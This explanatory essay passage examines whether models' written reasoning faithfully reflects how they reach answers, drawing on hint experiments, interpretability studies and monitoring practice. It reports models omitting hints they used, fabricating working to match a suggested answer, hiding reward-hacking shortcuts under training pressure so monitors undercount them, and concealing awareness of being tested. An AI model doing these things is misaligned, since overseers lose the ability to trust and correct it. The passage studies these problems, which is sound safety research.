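Kambhampati compares the intermediate text to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. His working hypothesis is that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, a process he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the intermediate text adds material to the model's input that makes a good answer more probable. It may read as a train of thought, but it doesn't have to. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) suggest that the text may matter for giving the model a consistent pattern to fit, rather than for its meaning.

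In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against names he called "wishful mnemonics", such as UNDERSTAND for the main loop of a program. He advised calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether one could convince anybody that it implemented some part of understanding. Likewise, if people called a model's written reasoning "intermediate text", nobody would assume that it recorded a process, and anyone who thought it did would have to produce evidence.

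Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that the content of the written steps matters. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring ones did not. In a small DeepSeek model working on AIME problems, only 2.3 per cent of steps scored above 0.7, but those few largely decided the answer. Kambhampati's hypothesis is compatible with these results, because he allows that related words may help more than unrelated ones, but "mumbling" is a poor description of a step whose numbers carry through to the answer.

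He also doubts that a language model would describe its reasoning before giving a solution, because the description is harder to produce than a guess. Whether a model would guess instead depends on the problem. A guess at an AIME answer is almost always wrong, so training that rewards correct answers favors methods that work better than guessing.

### What readers take the text to show

Even when steps do affect one another, readers may not be able to tell which ones do. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for primary-school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people with degrees a sentence, how it would have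 changed, and four earlier sentences, and asked which of the four it depended on.

Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. The best score was 48 per cent. People with scientific or technical backgrounds did no better than the others, and neither did those who often used AI. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

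One example shows what the test measured. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. The sentence in question is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model wrote "So first, maybe I should find" and continued differently.

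A reader who chose the restatement would have been wrong about what made the model write that sentence at that point, but could reasonably have thought the 60 came from the restatement. The number was also in the original question, so deleting the restatement did not remove it. The model always picked its most probable next token, and a slight change can then switch it from one sentence to another that was almost as likely. Some of the dependencies in the test may therefore concern phrasing and order more than the mathematics. Most people chose correctly in a question about a dance class, where the sentence "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on "Let me calculate 25% of 16".

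People scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9 per cent on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Levy and colleagues did not test working written by people, so we don't know how much of the difficulty is specific to models. Their results are good evidence that readers can't reconstruct a model's process, sentence by sentence, from the text alone, but not that a teacher can't tell whether the working is valid.

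### Planting a hint

Altering steps in the written reasoning shows whether the text affected the answer, but it can't reveal an influence that the text leaves out. To detect such omissions, researchers ask a question with and without a hint in the prompt, select the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In one test from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models several worked examples in which the correct option was always A, then a new question with a different correct answer. Models often switched to A and wrote a plausible argument for it that didn't mention the pattern. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 per cent. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the design compares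 similar cases in which the bias changes the answer but never appears in the written reasoning. It therefore can't be true that the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

These were not reasoning models, but two models trained to reason at length had the same problem. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

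If a model's written reasoning mentions following a hint, the model almost certainly did follow it, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose a teacher thinks there is an even chance that a model used a hint. If the model mentions 25 per cent of the hints it uses, and never mentions one it didn't use, finding no mention lowers the probability only to 43 per cent.

Disclosure varies a great deal with the model and the hint. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* gives models a combined score for faithfulness and verbosity. When the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7 per cent and the non-reasoning model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9 per cent. The researchers also note that in 67 to 76 per cent of cases the models kept their correct answer despite a misleading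 cue, and that many didn't mention the cue. Leaving it out isn't necessarily unfaithful, because a model that read the cue and ignored it has no influence to report.

The test is also becoming harder to run. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which left few cases to count. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show what the model would disclose when a clue does sway it.

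#### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests wrongly count an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A student might glance at a neighbour's answer, try the two-case method because 821 looks right, and hand in working that doesn't mention the glance. The working would leave out a cause, but the student may have gone through every step in it. Similarly, a hint may influence which steps a model writes, and those steps may then determine the answer.

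They also find that models disclose more when they are allowed to write more or are sampled more times. This is partly arithmetic, since if a model mentions a hint in 25 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of eight will mention it. That helps a tester who can run the model eight times, but is less reassuring to somebody who has only one page of working and wants to know what it omits.

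Whether an omission matters depends on the claim. The student's page is reasonable evidence that the student can carry out the two-case method, but bad evidence that the student would have thought of the method, or got the answer, without the neighbour. An unmentioned hint is a serious problem for the process claim, which says that the answer was derived and not picked up from a cue.

### When a model needs the text

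Nwadike and colleagues accept that written reasoning can be unfaithful but think it is still the best thing to evaluate, because outsiders can check and alter it. They therefore treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve, and ask anyone who offers written reasoning as evidence to report how far the answer depends on it. This rule is sound, and it means that written reasoning is weak evidence until someone has measured that dependence.

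A finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, helps show when written reasoning is stronger evidence. Most hints in the earlier experiments were so simple that a model could use them without writing any reasoning. If a hint says the answer is A, for example, the model only has to print A. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, and examined cases where a clue took work to use. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that it was using one.

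This fits the argument, based on the limits of a single forward pass, that a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Dots can't replace that text. They give the model more positions to compute in, but they are the same whatever the model has found so far, so they can't carry an intermediate result forward to the next pass the way a number the model writes down can.

Both sides can therefore be right about different problems. The sceptics' doubts apply when a model could have answered without writing anything, because its written reasoning may be a justification added to an answer it already had. If the problem is too long for that, the model has to work out part of the answer in writing, and the written reasoning is much more likely to show what it did.

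A teacher with enough access can find out which case applies. The table gives invented results for three models on new versions of the letters problem.

| What comes before the answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 3% | 3% |
| Dots, or working for another problem | 87% | 70% | 4% |
| Its own working | 90% | 72% | 90% |

Model A hardly needs to write out its working, so the working is weak evidence of how it gets its answers. Model B, like the networks trained on swapped searches, benefits from the extra room but not from what it writes. Only Model C depends on what its own working contains. The middle row needs some caution, because a model that has never been trained on dots might do badly with them just because they are unfamiliar.

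Model C needs the text, so its tokens have to carry information. Even so, a model could in principle write that information in a form that readers misunderstand. METR's result is evidence that the models it tested mostly didn't do this. Whether a later model does depends on how its developer trained it.

### How training changes what the text is worth

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually rewards only the result and ignores the written reasoning. A model trained this way has no reason to hide anything in that reasoning, but also no particular reason to make it faithful. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages faithful text. If the developer also rewards or penalises what the text contains, it may start to reflect what the grader scores highly.

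Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case of this. To estimate how training affects written reasoning, Google analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on what the model wrote. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a reward without doing the task as intended.

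During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

If the features in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 it took at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model was still admitting to most of its shortcuts, but apparently in fewer or milder words, so somebody who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem was going away.

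After this training, working that mentioned no shortcut was much weaker evidence that the model had taken none. Suppose there is an even chance that the model took a shortcut on some task, and that it never mentions one it didn't take. If its working mentions none, the probability that it took one would be about 10 per cent at the start of training and 27 per cent at the end, and a reader could not tell from the working alone which figure to use.

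Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. But both runs were small and did not feed into any product, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large model.

The case is also relevant to the proposal to train models to be more faithful. Nwadike and colleagues recommend methods for this, some of which reward a model when altering a step in its reasoning changes its answer. These rewards target the connection between the text and the answer, so they are less likely than a penalty on the text's content to teach a model to avoid certain words. It would still be wise to test the trained model with hints that were not used in training.

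Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. A model that can keep a topic out of its reasoning when asked could presumably also do so when training rewards it.

### Summaries in place of the text

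Most users of commercial models never see the text that these experiments are about. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has not published its models' raw reasoning since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released the rewritten summary, but when the magazine asked OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck about the proof, he said that the company had released the chain of thought and "You can just go and look at it."

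A reader can still check whether the argument in a summary is valid. If a summary of the letters problem sets out the two cases correctly, the teacher has a sound argument for 821, regardless of what wrote it. A summary is much less useful for the other questions. If it leaves out a hint, the model may have mentioned the hint and the summariser dropped it. Researchers also need the original text to alter a step and have the model continue from there. Zhao et al. and Levy et al. therefore worked with open models, so their figures may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

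Companies can give evaluators more access than they give the public. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to establish whether such monitoring could be misleading.

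## Checking the output against the inside of the model

Anyone with a copy of a model can examine the calculations behind an answer instead of relying on what the model writes about them. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this mechanistic interpretability. He contrasts it with behavioural interpretability, which looks only at a system's inputs and outputs. Changing the numbers in a problem and planting a hint in the prompt are behavioural methods. Evidence from inside the model bears more directly on the process claim but is much harder to get.

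### Reading and altering a model's activity

As a model processes a token, its layers add their results to a shared list of numbers, which later layers read. Certain patterns in these numbers, called features, stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. Researchers can read features with a probe, a small program trained to work out a fact from the numbers alone. If a probe can detect that a problem comes from the AIME, the numbers contain that information, but the model may not use it.

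Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and watching the output. For example, when a team at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge, even when it was irrelevant.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) read and altered the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons, the basic units of the network, seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used a replacement for part of the network, built from features that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, explains how such a replacement is trained. The one for Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers traced which features activated which on the way to an answer and drew a diagram of the result. Because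 the diagram describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so they tested it by suppressing or strengthening the same features in Haiku itself.

Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence or first identified the state as Texas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

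A swap like this is better evidence than suppression alone. Damage in many places could stop a model from answering "Austin", but accidental damage would rarely make it name the capital of California. An equivalent test for the letters problem would replace the activity for G with the activity for H and see whether the answer changed from 821 to 893.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. It used two paths at once. One worked with the rough size of the numbers and estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ended in 5. Neither path could give the answer alone, but together they gave 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92.

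When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same features active as before.

The answer is correct, and the process claim holds for it. Like most people, Haiku had memorised that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5, but it built 95 from partial results that depended on the numbers in the question. Its method is unlike the one taught in schools, so the case doesn't support the claim that the model reasons as people do. Haiku's description of its method is false, although the procedure it describes is valid and gives the right answer.

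Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because Haiku learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever parameter adjustments made its totals correct. This is what we would expect from the mimicry argument.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in passages that don't look like sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year of publication. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which a stored answer to "36 + 59" could not explain.

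### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Experiments with hints can show that a model left an influence out of its written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues traced such an influence inside Haiku. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that somebody had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied by 5 and got 4.

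The diagram indicated that Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku moved away from 0.8. When they suggested a different final answer, its working changed to reach that answer. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so checking the working to one decimal place would have revealed no error.

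For comparison, the researchers used a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate. It found the root correctly whatever answer they suggested, although its working sometimes included second-guessing. The same model can therefore write faithful working for one problem and invented working for another that looks similar.

Lindsey and colleagues already had a good idea of what they would find, which makes the case easier than a real audit. Their method also doesn't trace why a model attends to one part of a prompt rather than another, so they could not say why Haiku used the hint.

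### Othello, orbits and taxis

Older research tests whether a model that predicts something well has learned the facts behind it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Using probes, they could still tell from the network's activity which squares were empty and what colour of disc was on each of the others. When they altered the activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network was using a representation of the board.

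Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a very different result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits well. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, but its force predictions were inaccurate. The formula that best fitted them differed from Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

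These results are compatible. The legal moves in Othello depend on the position of the discs, so keeping track of the board greatly helps a network predict them. But it is possible to predict a planet's path without knowing about any force, as Kepler did decades before Newton. Good predictions are evidence that a model has learned the underlying law only to the extent that they would be hard to make without it.

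The orbit experiment also leaves open whether the model contained something closer to Newton's law that the extra training failed to bring into use. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a dispute that shows why this matters. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. It nearly always made legal turns, but some of its routes implied impossible streets, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was far from learning the city's street map.

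Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas later looked inside the model and recovered an accurate map. They traced the errors to how the model tracked its position on that map. On detours and unusually long trips, the position signal was too weak, so noise could activate the wrong intersection. If they are right, the model made these errors despite having an accurate map. Their full analysis was still forthcoming in September 2026 and would be worth repeating independently.

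### Several mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann argue that cases like these are typical, and that a language model's answer usually comes from several mechanisms working in parallel, some much more reliable than others, with nothing controlling them. They compare it to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. The jury eventually delivers one verdict, and outsiders can't tell whose notes decided it.

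They have a good deal of evidence for this. Even in the Dallas example, Haiku had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues searched twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, and found several sets with little overlap. (GPT-2 is a base model, so this result may not carry over to post-trained ones.)

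The mechanisms can also work against each other. Researchers found one mechanism that correctly detects whether an argument is valid, but others that respond to how plausible the argument sounds can override it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if it had an implausible premise, such as "All vegetations are institutions".

An AI model can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, then completed one by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. A teacher who heard a student explain the rhyme scheme correctly would reasonably expect the student to be able to follow it.

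#### Why one good answer licenses less

An invented example shows the effect on what we can infer. Suppose a sound method always works, while a shortcut works on 80 per cent of ordinary problems and 10 per cent of unusual ones. A student always uses the same one of these two methods, and the teacher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is the sound one. The teacher should then expect the student to solve an unusual problem with a probability of 64 per cent. That rises to 69 per cent after the student gets one ordinary problem right, and to 94 per cent after ten.

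Now suppose a model has both methods and switches between them at random, using the sound one 60 per cent of the time. Its chance of solving an unusual problem is also 64 per cent, but ten right answers don't change that chance, because the method it used on those problems doesn't determine which it will use next. Real models don't switch at random, and testers would have to estimate how often a model uses each method. But the example shows why success on ordinary problems can be a worse guide to a model than to a person.

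Queloz and Beckmann accept that human minds also contain many competing processes. But they argue that people have ways of making their partial knowledge cohere, such as working things out on paper, and that the usual inferences about people therefore mostly succeed. This makes the difference between people and models one of degree, and it could shrink, since a model that writes out its reasoning and checks its work is doing something similar.

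#### Sound, recruited and in control

Queloz and Beckmann propose a definition of understanding that allows for many mechanisms. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry" for the task. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states correspond to the parts of the subject that matter, and it uses this correspondence in a way that would reliably give right answers if it controlled the output. It must meet four conditions:

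- It is present somewhere in the model.
- The case at hand activates it.
- The model applies it correctly, which the taxi model failed to do when it lost its place.
- It controls the output, unlike the mechanism for judging validity when the others overrode it.

Several mechanisms can meet these conditions together. A rough estimate alone would be a poor way to add two numbers, but combined with the sum's last digit it can give the exact answer. Queloz and Beckmann therefore warn against concluding that a model doesn't understand a task just because it uses a crude shortcut for part of it. They also warn against finding one sound mechanism and assuming that the model has no other, since a different mechanism may produce the answer to the next problem.

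Their definition includes conditions that the process claim does not. A model could derive an answer by steps that depend on the problem and still use an unsound method, like a student who forgets to carry when adding. The extra conditions matter to anyone deciding whether to trust the model's next answer.

### Whether anyone can apply this to a large model

Researchers can already come fairly close to identifying how a model reaches an answer when the task is narrow and the model's parameters are public. Feucht and colleagues, whom Queloz and Beckmann cite, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes eight months after June. The model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months as they had expected. The same 28 neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Such a general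 mechanism gives much better grounds for trusting the next answer than a stored fact about June would, provided the model keeps using it.

Nobody can do this for everything a large model does. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also chose which cases to publish. A diagram typically explains one token of output, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

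Queloz and Beckmann reply that a model can be assessed on one type of task without reconstructing the whole model. They also argue that results from small models show what larger ones could learn, and that larger models seem if anything to generalise better. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't show which mechanism a particular large model uses for a particular problem. The condition about control is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to intervene in the model and repeat the test over the whole range of cases their claim covers.

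Looking inside the model is not always worth the effort. There are only 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so the easiest way to find out whether Haiku adds them reliably is to ask it all 10,000 sums. Internal evidence is more useful when there are too many cases to test, or they vary too much.

People without access to a model's parameters have to rely on behavioural tests, which Queloz and Beckmann accept as hints. They suggest testing the model on new and varied problems, and checking whether a model that performs a task well can also explain it and spot mistakes in it.

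#### Changing priorities

The research groups best placed to fully explain a large model have turned to other work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely, but found this difficult and now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

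One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models need to write out their reasoning for fewer problems, evidence from inside the model becomes more valuable.

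Nick Cammarata is more optimistic about a full account. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence that neurons respond to unrelated things. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units he examined have one main job and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

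Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that the neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron does would not be enough to explain an answer to the letters problem. Researchers would still have to work out how a great many neurons combined to produce it.

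### Turning activity into text

Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has proved easier than accounting for it completely. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a piece of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activity.

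Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to look for things the model had not written down. They found cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. This helps in interpreting test scores, because the outputs alone would not have revealed it.

The descriptions need checking because the reward depends on the reconstruction, and nothing in training directly requires a description to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle settle on wording that helps the second copy but misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and confirmed their main findings by other methods.

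Chalmers points out a further difficulty for any method that detects only which concepts are active. A model might represent a proposition because it believes it, has it as a goal or is supposing it. In the letters problem, activity that stands for "G comes first in the last word" could be a conclusion or one of the two cases the model is considering. Chalmers would like researchers to build systems that log all of a model's most relevant attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, over time, which he regards as a long-term project.

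According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translated description of how a model solved a problem is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test. It becomes much stronger evidence once somebody alters the activity it describes and the answer changes as predicted.
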